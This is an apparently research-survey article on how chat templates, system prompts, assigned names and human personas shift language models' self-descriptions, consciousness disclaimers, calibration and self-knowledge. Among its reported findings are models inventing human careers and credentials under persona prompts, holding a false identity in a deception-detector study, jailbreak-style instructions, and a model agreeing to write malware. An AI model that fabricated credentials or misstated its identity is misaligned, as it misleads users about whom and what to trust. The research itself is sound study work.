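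Ten of the forty prompts were about the model itself, such as a request to describe what was happening computationally as it wrote. Each model answered every prompt ten times per condition, and Claude Opus 4.8 classified all 9,600 replies. A reply counted as a disclaimer if the model denied having inner experience or capabilities, or described them as limited, as in "I'm just a language model". It counted as experiential if the model claimed to have inner experience, as in "I feel" or "I wonder". Maczan labelled 87 replies by hand and agreed with Claude on every disclaimer.

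| Replies to prompts about the model | Base model, plain text | Instruct model, plain text | Instruct model, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Talk of felt experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |
| Strength of self-reference (0 to 2) | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |

Training made both disclaimers and talk of felt experience more common. The chat template then made disclaimers even more common and almost eliminated talk of felt experience, and the direction was the same in all eight models. When asked what it feels like to be itself, Gemma 2 9B replied inside the template that it has no feelings, but on plain text it described "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me".

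The template also made models talk about themselves without being asked to. When a prompt stated that there was no user request and told the model to generate, the self-reference score rose from 0.09 on plain text to 0.63 with the template. On ordinary factual questions, such as how a combustion engine works, the score stayed near zero in every condition.

These are changes in self-report. The disclaimer category combines denials of feelings with statements about ability, and Maczan did not check whether the limits that models mentioned were real. A model that writes "I can't truly understand" more often isn't necessarily better at identifying what it can't do.

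### Producing disclaimers from inside the model

Maczan then looked for a way to produce the same change without the template. In three instruct models, Maczan took the average activations at a middle layer while the model was disclaiming and subtracted the average while it was not, giving a vector *d*. To steer a new reply toward disclaiming, Maczan added 2*d* to that layer's activations at every generated word fragment, or subtracted 2*d* to steer away from it. Fewer than 1% of replies were broken with a multiplier of 2, compared with 15% with a multiplier of 3.

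| Disclaimer rate | Plain text | Plain text, direction added | Template | Template, direction added | Template, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 70% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 65% |

Adding the direction on plain text raised every model's disclaimer rate to at least the rate the template produces. The direction can therefore cause disclaimers, but the template may produce them in another way. Maczan did not trace how the markers lead to that direction, and used the same prompts to find and test it, so its effect on new prompts could be smaller.

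Because any large enough disturbance might change a model's replies, Maczan also added a random vector of the same length as the disclaimer direction as a control. The random vector had little effect in Llama and Gemma, but it lowered Qwen's disclaimer rate by 25 percentage points, which the paper does not explain. Subtracting the disclaimer direction had lowered Qwen's rate by only 10 points, so that fall is no evidence that the direction carries disclaimers in Qwen. The 30-point rise from adding the direction is stronger evidence, because the random vector lowered the rate. Repeating the control with many random vectors would show how unusual either change is.

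Disclaimers and talk of felt experience also had different directions inside the models. Lowering the disclaimer rate left talk of felt experience mostly unchanged. A prompt that stops a model from disclaiming therefore doesn't necessarily make it claim feelings. A study that measures only one could miss a change in the other.

### Where denials of consciousness come from

Training may help explain why a few markers have this much influence. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Kristina Šekrst of the University of Zagreb traced one kind of self-description, the denial of consciousness, through the training of two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2. Their developers have published the training data, or close equivalents, along with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Pythia learned from the Pile, a text collection assembled before chatbot transcripts were common,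 while OLMo 2 learned from newer text that includes them.

Šekrst first counted how often the phrase "as an AI language model" occurs in training data. It never occurs in the 383 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of the Pile. In Dolma, a close proxy for the web text that OLMo 2 learned from, it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens. In the example conversations used in supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of OLMo's assistant training, it occurs about 2,660 times per billion. Ordinary phrases do not show this increase. For example, "I don't have time" is more than three times as common in Dolma as in the example conversations.

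The study then tracked what the models had learned across 66 checkpoints. One test used the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. Contrary to Šekrst's expectation, OLMo did not pick up the standard denial from web text about chatbots. After four trillion tokens, it gave "access" 96% of the probability and "feelings" 0.1%. Supervised fine-tuning on roughly 0.65 billion tokens then raised "feelings" to 25%.

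The next stage, preference optimisation, trains a model towards the preferred reply in each of many pairs. It hardly changed the probability of "feelings", but on ten direct questions, most of them about inner life, affirmative answers fell from 25% to 12% and denials rose from 44% to 61%. Nobody making the training data could observe whether the model had feelings, so they could not have selected replies for accuracy on this point.

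In the example conversations, the denials appear in the assistant's turn, and the resulting behaviour depends heavily on the markers of that turn. The table shows how often OLMo's base model and the finished assistant give these denials, with and without the chat template.

| Share of denials | Base model, plain text | Finished assistant, plain text | Finished assistant, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
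| Asked directly | 41% | 36% | 59% |
| Asked after a statement that it has no inner life | 54% | 49% | 92% |

Without the chat template, the finished assistant denied an inner life no more often than the base model did. It called itself an AI in 5% of replies, compared with 34% with the template. These figures come from a simple word search that counted "no" and "I don't" as denials. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the levels for plain text, which partly reflect how common those words are.

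Šekrst calls the template the strongest framing factor in the study, ahead of any deliberate rewording. This holds for the question that follows the statement about inner life, where the template added 43 points and the statement added 33 within the template. For the direct question, however, the template added only 23 points. Telling the finished assistant to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly had a larger effect than either the template or the statement. When asked whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 replies without that instruction and in 6 of 25 with it.

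Telling the model that it has no inner life raised denials by 13 points on plain text and by 33 inside the chat template, the format in which people normally use the model. An experiment on plain text could therefore seriously underestimate the effect of a system prompt.

These results come from models with 0.41 to 1.4 billion parameters, and Šekrst followed the stages of assistant training only in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. Current commercial assistants are far larger and have had much more assistant training. Plain text is also an unusual input for a chat-trained model, so removing the template does more than take away a label. The somewhat larger models that Maczan tested kept about two thirds of their disclaimers on plain text, which suggests that models vary in how much they depend on the template, although the prompts and scoring also differed.

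### Assistant training and the template as causes of miscalibration

The template affects calibration less than self-description, at least when researchers read confidence directly from the probabilities of possible answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, to six openly available models, a smaller and a larger version each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Like Maczan, they tested each as a base model on plain text, an instruct model on plain text, and an instruct model with its template. They took the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence in that option.

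Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the instruct models on plain text and 0.22 with the template. Assistant training therefore added about 0.13 and the template about 0.03. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points with training and another 1.1 with the template, so the models answered slightly better while their confidence became less accurate.

The averages combine models with very different results. Training added only 2 points of calibration error in Llama 3.1 70B but 32 in Gemma 3 4B. The template's contribution ranged from 0.2 points in Qwen3 4B to 4.9 in Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the small template effect could come from a change in the prompt's opening sentence, which announced a question and its answer in the plain format but told the model to answer the question in the chat format.

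Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured the models' confidence in three ways. In the first, the model judged whether an answer was correct, and the researchers read the probability it gave to the word "true". In the second, the model stated its confidence as a percentage. In the third, it chose one of seven labels from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted into equally spaced numbers from 0 to 1.

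Another test measured the model's confidence in each of the four answer options, not just the one it preferred. This shows whether a model gives low confidence to wrong answers as well as high confidence to right ones. Instruct models were again worse calibrated than base models on average. The chat template added 2 to 6 points of expected calibration error (ECE), depending on the method, though it reduced the error in some models.

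### The same answer in the assistant's or the user's turn

The main experiment tested for what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call an ownership bias. The model received a question and an answer, with the answer placed either in the assistant's earlier reply or in the user's message. It then rated its confidence that the answer was correct. The table's middle column shows how much higher average confidence was when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The other columns give the average ECE over the six models.

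| Way of asking | ECE, base model, plain text | ECE, instruct model, plain text | Extra confidence in "own" answers | ECE, answer in the assistant's turn | ECE, answer in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 15.8 points | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 18.1 points | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Verbal label | 0.34 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 0.50 | 0.24 |

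Average confidence was higher for "own" answers in every model and with every way of asking. The largest gap was 46 points, for Qwen3 30B with verbal labels. Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of 11 points on the probability of "true", but only 1.5 on percentages and 2.5 on verbal labels. Its gaps were much larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 37 points on the probability of "true" and 17 on percentages.

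Because only one of the four options is correct, a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn, depending on how the question was asked, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's turn. The models were overconfident in both cases, but more so about answers attributed to them.

The researchers repeated the test on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and on MMLU questions without answer options. Average gaps ranged from 7.5 to 19.6 points. The effect varied there too, with Gemma 3 27B showing gaps of only 2 to 3 points on GSM8K. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model they tested, showed gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points on the original MMLU questions, so the effect isn't confined to small open models.

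Changing only who appears to have given an answer can therefore change the model's stated confidence as much as an instruction to look for faults did in the experiments by Kaddour and colleagues. Anyone comparing two system prompts has to keep the answer in the same turn and refer to it in the same way. Otherwise, a difference that seems to come from the model's new identity could come from a change in the answer's apparent author.

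### Presenting the answer as the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose using this effect to improve calibration. A developer lets the model answer as usual, copies the answer into a new user message together with the question, and asks how likely it is to be correct. This requires one more request but no further training. On MMLU, it reduced average ECE by 10 points for the probability of "true", 18 for percentages and 26 for verbal labels.

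With verbal labels, the result was better calibrated than the base models, with an error of 0.24 against 0.34. With percentages, it was slightly worse than the base models, and with the probability of "true", its error was still about twice theirs. The benefit also varied by model. Qwen3 4B's error fell from 0.54 to 0.13 with verbal labels but barely improved with the probability of "true".

An uninformed rater that assigned 25% to every option would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. With the remedy, the models' average Brier scores were 0.21, 0.35 and 0.18 for the three ways of asking, so only verbal labels beat the uninformed rater, and only slightly. Some models did much better than average. Both Qwen3 models scored about 0.06 with verbal labels, which required separating right options from wrong ones quite well.

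There is good evidence that the remedy improves calibration, but its effect on the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones is untested, because the paper doesn't report AUROC. Its clearest example is a group of wrong options that received confidence near zero in the user's turn and up to 60% in the assistant's. This rise brings wrong answers closer to right ones on the scale but doesn't necessarily change their order. Low ratings also have more room to rise than high ones.

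### Ownership or distrust of users

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that it was confident, since otherwise it would have given a different one. In the multiple-choice test, however, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer. The model would not have chosen at least three of them, so it could not have been remembering why it picked them. The effect comes from attributing the answer to the model, and it shows how readily a model treats a false record of what it said as true.

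The wording of the question, as well as the position of the answer, indicated whose answer it was. For percentages and verbal labels, the prompts in the paper's appendix ask about "your answer" when it is in the assistant's turn and "the answer" when it is in the user's. The experiment therefore combines a hidden marker with an explicit pronoun, and the published results don't show how much each contributes. Asking the same question in both conditions would separate their effects.

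The gap could also arise because models discount what users say. Earlier research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would predict the opposite, since a sycophantic model should rate the user's answer higher. But asking a model whether a user's answer is correct is like asking it to mark homework, and it may have learned to be critical in that situation without distrusting users in general.

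The results for instruct models on plain text provide a rough test, because plain text doesn't mark who gave the answer. Their ECE was 0.27, 0.55 and 0.45 for the three ways of asking, much closer to the results for the assistant's turn than to those for the user's. Putting an answer in the user's turn seems to lower confidence more than putting it in the assistant's turn raises it. This favours the idea that models are more critical of users' answers, though plain text is unfamiliar to instruct models and may have its own effects.

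An experiment that didn't involve a user's answer provides some support for a real ownership effect. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. The models then received advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy, and made a final choice. The researchers left the model's first answer visible in the conversation in one condition and replaced it with "xx" in the other.

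Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice was blank, it never changed a visible answer. A model might stick to any answer it can see, whoever gave it, so this comparison does not separate the effect of ownership from the effect of visibility. But distrust of users cannot explain the difference, because the model received the same kinds of advice in both conditions.

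Gemma did not generally discount outside sources, either. Kumaran and colleagues calculated how far its confidence should have moved, given its initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy, and found that it gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer. A model can thus be biased toward its earlier answer and still overreact to criticism. Because the experiment measured changes of mind after advice, it supports the ownership reading only indirectly and cannot show how much of the 16 to 27 points in the other study is due to ownership.

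Even when a model treats its own text differently from someone else's, the cause may be a conversational habit rather than a belief about its own reliability. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how well models correct errors in their own output with how well they correct the same kind of error when someone else presents it. The shortfall on their own output, called the blind spot, averaged 64.5%. Forcing the models to continue with a word that signals a correction reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and even "But" or "However" helped. The models could find the errors, but their training included few examples of an assistant interrupting itself to correct a mistake.

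## Prompts that name the model or describe it as an agent

No published study appears to have given a model different descriptions of its identity and scored its predictions of its own success under each one. A few studies come close. Blandfort and Pawar scored models' predictions of their own behaviour, but they varied whom the question was about and kept the model's description the same. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) asks models to predict, for example, whether an edit to the prompt would change their answer, then checks the prediction. In one case, the model predicted no change, but its answer went from 623 to 622. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) compares six system prompts for training a model to state its confidence, but the variations it describes are in the instructions, such as how finely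 to divide the confidence scale.

Other experiments do change the model's name or description, but they measure things like which company the model favours or how often it answers "I don't know", rather than predicted success.

### One line that names the model

A model may have a name on a company's website but not when a developer uses it through the API. Lehr and colleagues discovered this by accident when they gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 a list of very positive and very negative words and asked them to write one of two model names after each. A model that always put its own name beside the positive words and its rival's beside the negative ones would score 100%, and a model with no preference would score 50%. On the websites, all three scored between 87% and 98%. Through the API, GPT-4o scored 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini.

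The researchers then added one line to the API system prompt that gave the model either its true name or a rival's. They reran the word task with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and added a version with pronouns ("I" and "mine" against "they" and "theirs") to test whether the model identified with the name. Each condition had 240 separate queries. The table shows how often the models paired their real name with "me" words and with good words.

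| Model and rival | "Me" words, true name in prompt | "Me" words, rival's name in prompt | Good words, true name in prompt | Good words, rival's name in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini | 98% | 6% | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, Claude | 99% | 0.1% | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT | 81% | 44% | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude | 77% | 4% | 90% | 12% |

Both self-identification and preference followed the assigned name. The one partial exception was Gemini under the name ChatGPT, where both measures were near 50%. Models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families also preferred their own names when the prompt identified them correctly, but this preference weakened or reversed when the prompt gave them a false name.

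To test whether the effect depended on a famous name's reputation, the researchers invented a model called Kingo. A model whose prompt called it Kingo still came to prefer Ramp AI, the fictitious company that had supposedly built it. Mentioning a name was not enough to produce the effect, since "You are not ChatGPT" often made the model prefer the rival more strongly, even though it contains the same name as "You are ChatGPT".

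Lehr and colleagues also tested whether the model was playing a part to please the user. They told it to be neutral and unbiased, reasoning that a model playing a role would switch to an unbiased one. Gemini's preferences did not change and GPT-4o's fell only slightly. The model could still have been playing a part, because it can act as ChatGPT and treat its answers as neutral. The pronoun results are more helpful. With no system prompt, and with words like "me" and "them" in place of the names, both models strongly preferred "me". They may therefore have learned in training to associate "me" with good words, so that the prompt only had to tell them which name goes with "me".

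The models' ratings still reflected what they had learned about the world after the name changed. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, got better ratings than Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, even from GPT-4o under its own name. GPT-4o favoured Altman in 38% of pairings when it was called ChatGPT and in 9% when it was given the rival's name.

In another set of experiments, with 11,520 queries, the researchers posed as managers asking for advice on job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot. The chatbot scenario is the closest to self-assessment, because the model rates the safety of a product that runs on a named model. When it was named ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the GPT-powered chatbot 4.77 out of 7 and the Gemini-powered one 4.61. When it was named Gemini, it rated them 4.57 and 5.12. Across all the scenarios, the option linked to the assigned name got significantly higher ratings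 in 20 of 24 comparisons.

The line in the prompt contained no information about how safe either chatbot was, so GPT-4o had no grounds for changing its ratings. Lehr and colleagues did not measure the chatbots' safety, so their results can't show which ratings were more accurate. An assigned name might change a model's estimate of its own success in the same way, but none of the 72 experiments measured such estimates.

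### When a false name holds

A model that answers to a false name may have accepted it as fact or may be acting. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, tried to tell the two apart by giving Google's Gemini ordinary system prompts that described it as Qwen, a model from another company. A typical prompt introduced a helpful AI assistant and gave its name, developer and company.

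Gemini kept identifying as Qwen when the prompt plainly stated that it was Qwen. It returned to its real identity only after long questioning and convincing evidence that it should ignore the prompt, or in response to contrived prompts resembling jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's training. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are" or "Act like you are" Qwen, Gemini dropped the role once it was told it could stop role-playing. Gemini did not hold on to an identity in the same way when the prompt plainly stated that it was a fictional character or a political figure.

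Smith and colleagues conclude that a plausible statement can change what the model believes about its identity. They reject the idea that Gemini was only obeying its system prompt, because "Pretend you are Qwen" is also an instruction and did not have the same effect. However, obedience could also explain this difference. The word "pretend" implies another identity to return to, so a model that only followed instructions would also drop the role when asked. Under "You are Qwen", a request to stop role-playing has no obvious role to refer to. The researchers do not give success rates for these tests, describe some observations as anecdotal, and warn that other models may respond differently.

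The researchers also asked several models whether they would be likely to receive the Qwen prompts in real use. Most rated them plausible. Gemini seemed to interpret "you" as any AI assistant, so the researchers reworded the question to refer to the specific model being asked. All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash still rated the prompts plausible in most cases.

Smith and colleagues could persuade Gemini that it was Qwen by putting the false name in the system prompt, but not easily when the system prompt was empty. Other models seem easier to mislead about their origins. *STEMMA* (2026) tested models with adversarial prompts and found that they sometimes claimed to come from another developer, most often a well-known one such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

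*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method for training a model to accept whatever fact appears in a marked part of its prompt, and sets a stricter standard for belief. The model passes only if it answers as though the fact were true and presents it as its own knowledge. It fails if it writes something like "the provided facts say", even in its reasoning. The paper also measures how deep a belief goes by checking whether it carries over to distantly related questions, survives a direct challenge, and is represented inside the model the way genuine knowledge is.

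Gemini's insistence that it was Qwen passes a version of the second check. The preferences for Ramp AI and for the assigned model's chatbot are some evidence on the first check, since the prompt mentioned neither. Neither study examined the models' internals.

A false name would not improve a model's self-knowledge even if the model fully accepted it. If Gemini believed it was Qwen and reasoned well, it would predict Qwen's success rate, which would be wrong for Gemini wherever the two models differ.

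### Describing the model as incapable

A description can also make a claim about the model's competence, which a researcher can check against what the model does. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with methods from psychology in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They relied on Aaron Beck's theory, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, that a few core beliefs people hold about themselves shape how they react to events, what they notice and whether they try.

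The researchers had GPT-4o write short reactions to everyday events, each reflecting one of six beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. They then trained separate versions of openly available models, each on about 340 reactions for a single belief. The system prompt was always the same and described the model as "an ordinary person talking with a counselor", not as an AI.

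To test the effect on the models' answers, Wu and colleagues added the option "I don't know" to multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. The "incapable" versions gave this option 7 to 16 percentage points more probability than the "capable" ones. Without the extra option, the two versions' accuracy differed by no more than 2.2 points. Among the questions that both got right, "I don't know" was 2.7 to 5.6 times as probable in the "incapable" version.

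The phrase "I don't know" appeared in 4 of the 343 "incapable" reactions and in 5 of the "worthless" ones, yet training on the "worthless" reactions had a smaller effect on this test, so the models had not simply picked up the phrase from their training examples. The "incapable" versions were also 9 to 14 points more likely to stop instead of trying again after being told that their answer to a mathematics problem was wrong.

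Training had therefore changed how readily the models answered while leaving their knowledge about the same. It is less clear whether training changed how well they could tell what they knew. Suppose the "capable" version declines 5% of the questions it would get right and 10% of those it would get wrong, and the "incapable" version declines 20% of the questions it would get right. If the "incapable" version also declines 25% of those it would get wrong, it has mostly become more reluctant to answer. If it declines 80% of them, it has become much better at picking out what it doesn't know. The comparison on questions that both versions answered correctly can't distinguish these cases, because it leaves out the questions they would get wrong.

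Stated confidence, by contrast, depended on whether the trained belief was positive or negative, both for beliefs about being lovable and for beliefs about being capable. This suggests that the general tone of a self-description can affect a model's stated confidence, even if the description doesn't mention ability.

Wu and colleagues then put the belief in the prompt instead of training the models on it. They used a one-sentence statement, a description of 58 to 84 words, or the description followed by 8, 16 or 32 of the training examples. They tested four models on four tasks, including the "I don't know" questions, and prompting reproduced the effects of training in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Both exceptions involved Qwen3-8B on tasks linked to competence, where only training had an effect. Prompting alone made the other three models decline to answer more often.

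This is the best available evidence that a description of competence in a prompt changes whether a model gives an answer, but it has some weaknesses. The result for each combination is the largest effect among several prompts, which makes finding an effect more likely. The check that knowledge had stayed the same covered the trained versions, so it doesn't rule out that a model prompted to speak as an incapable person also gets more questions wrong, which would partly justify declining more often.

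The questionnaire used to measure the beliefs also suggests a difference between training and prompting. It describes 96 everyday situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. Nine clinically trained raters, who did not know which belief each reply was meant to express, matched them correctly 79.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. Both training and prompting made models choose more replies that fitted the belief. The effect of training remained after controlling for how closely each reply resembled the training text. A similar control reduced the effect of the description in the prompt from 0.28 to 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Prompted models may therefore have been choosing replies that sounded like the description, at least on the questionnaire.

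The trained beliefs also extended to other people. The models' answers to questions about another person, including one who had never appeared in the training examples, changed by nearly as much as their answers about themselves. Training had given the models a more general outlook in which people are capable or incapable. This outlook carried over to other roles. With the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", or with none, the models kept between 44% and 88% of the change in their questionnaire answers. It remains untested whether an AI assistant would respond to a prompt about its own incompetence as these models did in the role of an ordinary person.

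### Tool and agent descriptions

*Presume Competence* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, makes the most direct comparison between prompts that describe a model as a tool and prompts that describe it as an agent. Its three experiments cover 5,870 responses from nine models, each from a different organisation. One experiment measured hallucination, in which a model presents invented information as fact. The other two measured how often models complied with ethically doubtful requests and with jailbreak attempts.

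| Measure | Higher rate | Rate with the agent description |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 6.0% | 0.4% |
| Compliance with ethically doubtful requests | 47.0% | 13.0% |
| Compliance with jailbreak attempts | 46.9% | 22.5% |

According to the abstract, the tool description had the worst results on all three measures, but it does not identify the prompt behind each of the higher rates. In 250 responses, the change in hallucination would mean a fall from 15 cases to one. The preprint expresses the second result as Cohen's *h*, which makes differences between percentages comparable at different levels:

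$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1}-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

This formula gives 0.77 for the ethically doubtful requests and 0.37 for hallucination, which is between the conventional marks for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5).

The hallucination result matters most for self-knowledge, since a model that recognised the limits of its knowledge would invent less. But the preprint's agent condition is called "scaffolded agency", and if the scaffolding also encourages the model to admit uncertainty, that instruction alone could produce the fall in hallucination. A control in the preprint repeated the experiments with reworded prompts that shared only 7% to 21% of their word fragments with the originals, and all the effects remained, so they do not depend on particular words. However, a faithful paraphrase would preserve both the description of an agent and any instruction to admit uncertainty, so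 this control cannot separate their effects. Separating them would require testing a tool prompt with the instruction and an agent prompt without it.

A model can also hallucinate less by answering fewer questions, even if it can't tell which ones it would get right. In a control in *Presume Competence*, the agent description did not reduce compliance with harmless routine tasks. The description therefore probably didn't cause a general refusal to help, but it could still have led the model to decline more factual questions.

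The researchers asked all nine models for consent beforehand, and two refused to take part in conditions that they described as harmful. If the averages leave out those cases, each framing's average may cover a different set of models, which could explain part of the difference between framings.

### Informal experiments

In several experiments posted on internet forums, the prompt includes claims about the model's ability or identity. These experiments are informal and mostly small, and none measures the model's calibration under different identity descriptions.

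In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 4 of 12 long multiplication problems and gave up on most of the others. When the prompt told it not to doubt itself and that another instance had solved all twelve, it solved 6 or 7. Instructions to attempt every problem and work each one out by two methods raised the score to 12, while its stated confidence on the hardest problems stayed below 1%. If the result is sound, the wording changed the model's performance but barely changed its confidence. However, there were only four runs per condition, and the experimenter discarded one of them as an outlier. Encouragement also had much less effect than the instructions about effort and checking, which don't describe the model.

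In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was told that it was superintelligent. It did not behave significantly differently than under an ordinary prompt in 30 text-based games, each played once per prompt, but it refused more often when given 400 harmful requests. In one case selected by the experimenter, the model with the ordinary prompt agreed to write malware, reasoning that it lacked the skill to make the program work. Telling a model how capable it is could therefore affect its decisions by changing how it reasons about consequences. However, one selected case is weak evidence, and the experiment did not test whether the model could write working malware under either prompt.

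A third experiment gave five models identities that contradicted themselves, such as a description that tied the model to a single conversation and then called the conversation interchangeable. Across 4,200 trials in total, the models rated how much they would like to switch to other identities. They preferred coherent identities overall. But in 36 of 48 set-ups, a model with a contradictory identity in its system prompt gave that identity its highest average rating. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for most of this. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions, and sometimes explained them away when they were in its own prompt. The experiment has no error bars, but the pattern resembles the preference for an assigned name that Lehr and colleagues found. Because a model can approve of a description that contradicts itself and so cannot be accurate, its approval is not evidence that a description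 is accurate.

### Descriptions that deny an inner life

Some identity descriptions make claims about a model's inner experience. *When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, compares two prompts. Both ask the model to make 1,000 numbered observations of what happens inside it when it processes the question "what are you?", and to invent words for what it finds. The neutral prompt leaves open whether anything happens, while the deflationary prompt adds "You are statistical pattern-matching with no interiority."

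Dadfar counted words such as "loop", "shimmer" and "void" in the output of Llama 3.1 models, in batches of 200 runs. The deflationary prompt lowered their frequency by 1.17 standard deviations. Steering the model by adding a direction associated with self-examination to its activations raised the frequency by only 0.59 standard deviations. Under the deflationary prompt, some runs produced almost nothing and ended on words such as "NOTHING" or "ABSENCE".

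The drop may only reflect compliance with the prompt. In Šekrst's experiments, denials of consciousness likewise rose when the prompt had already ruled out an inner life.

Dadfar argues that the words nevertheless reflect something real in the computation. In 50 runs of self-examination, the model used "loop" and related words more often when the size of its activations changed less from one word fragment to the next. The correlation was 0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between runs. There was no such link when the model wrote about things like roller coasters, although the word was nine times as common there. But repetitive text might produce both steadier activations and more talk of loops, without the model detecting anything about itself.

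Even if a model's statements about its inner life do track its activations, they contain no prediction about a task that a researcher could score. A model might predict its test results perfectly or get every one wrong, whether it describes a rich inner life or denies having one.

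## Prompts that make the model a human professional

An instruct model normally presents itself as an AI and attributes its knowledge to training data. A prompt that casts it as a human professional gives it a different history, including a career it can't have had. Diep (2025), in *When Models Fabricate Credentials*, measured how often models still acknowledge being AIs under such a prompt. When a model prompted to be a neurosurgeon claims to have gone to medical school, a researcher can tell that the claim is false without first measuring what the model knows.

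### Four questions about knowledge

The sixteen models had between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters and came from seven developers, including Meta, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI. Each model received two neutral prompts, one empty and one for an AI assistant, and four professional personas: the renowned neurosurgeon, a financial advisor who has helped hundreds of clients, a small business owner who built a restaurant from scratch, and a classical musician who has toured internationally.

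Under every prompt, the model answered four questions in the same order within one conversation. The questions were how it had acquired its knowledge and expertise, where its ability to understand and reason came from, what the limits of its knowledge were, and how it knew that its explanations of itself described its own cognition rather than just sounding convincing. A person or an AI could answer all four truthfully, and none is directly about whether the model is an AI. Diep ran 50 conversations for each combination of model and prompt and collected 19,200 replies in total.

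Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each reply separately and judged whether it disclosed that its writer was an AI. The criteria were generous, so a mention of training data or a denial of personal experience was enough. Diep checked 200 of the replies by hand and agreed with the judge on 191. GPT-OSS-120B was also one of the sixteen models tested, but it was not told which model had written each reply.

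| Prompt | Source of knowledge | Origin of reasoning | Limits of knowledge | Accuracy of self-explanation | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeon | 3.1% | 27.0% | 27.4% | 39.0% | 24.1% |
| Classical musician | 3.4% | 29.1% | 29.6% | 45.0% | 26.7% |
| Small business owner | 5.1% | 39.2% | 39.7% | 53.3% | 34.3% |
| Financial advisor | 30.2% | 65.0% | 65.4% | 79.5% | 60.1% |
| AI assistant | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
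| No description | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Some of these rates differ between the paper's text and its tables. For the first question, the text gives 35.2% for the financial advisor and 3.6% for the neurosurgeon, while the tables give 30.2% and 3.1%. The figures here come from the tables, because the tables' rates for the four questions average to the overall rates. The later columns add up the question-to-question changes listed in the appendix.

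Without a human persona, the models almost always disclosed that they were AI. With a neurosurgeon persona, they did so in about a quarter of replies, and the judge counted a disclosure in only 3.1% of replies to the first question. The true rate for that question may be close to zero, because in the hand-checked sample the judge wrongly counted a disclosure in 8% of the replies that had stayed in character (7 of 87).

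### What the models report about their limits

The question about limits is the closest of the four to a test of self-knowledge, but it had almost no effect on disclosure. Disclosure rates rose by only 0.4 or 0.5 percentage points from the previous question under each of the four personas, while the questions about reasoning and self-explanation raised them by 12 to 35 points. One likely reason is that people have limits too, so a model can answer the question fully while staying in its role.

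Two conversations that Diep prints in full show how different the resulting accounts are. Prompted to be a neurosurgeon, Llama 4 Scout invented a career that included fellowships in cerebrovascular and spinal surgery. Asked about its limits, it named those two fields as its strengths and said that it might know less about children's neurosurgery or brain tumours. It added that it attends conferences to keep up and consults colleagues on difficult cases. These limits follow from the invented career. Nothing suggests that the model answers questions about the spine better than questions about tumours, so a user who believed the account would misjudge which answers to trust.

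Qwen3-235B, when prompted to be a financial advisor, disclosed from its first answer that it was an AI. It listed its limits as training data that ended in 2024, no access to current prices and no licence to give advice. It also predicted a gap that a user could check and act on: it had the 2023 contribution limits for American retirement accounts but might not have those for 2025.

Still, most of what Qwen3 reported is true of language models in general, and in its last answer it attributed its self-description to research papers and technical documents about them. The answer that disclosed being an AI is more accurate about what the model is, but it may be no better a guide to that model's particular mistakes. Nobody tested whether either model's list of limits matched the questions it got wrong.

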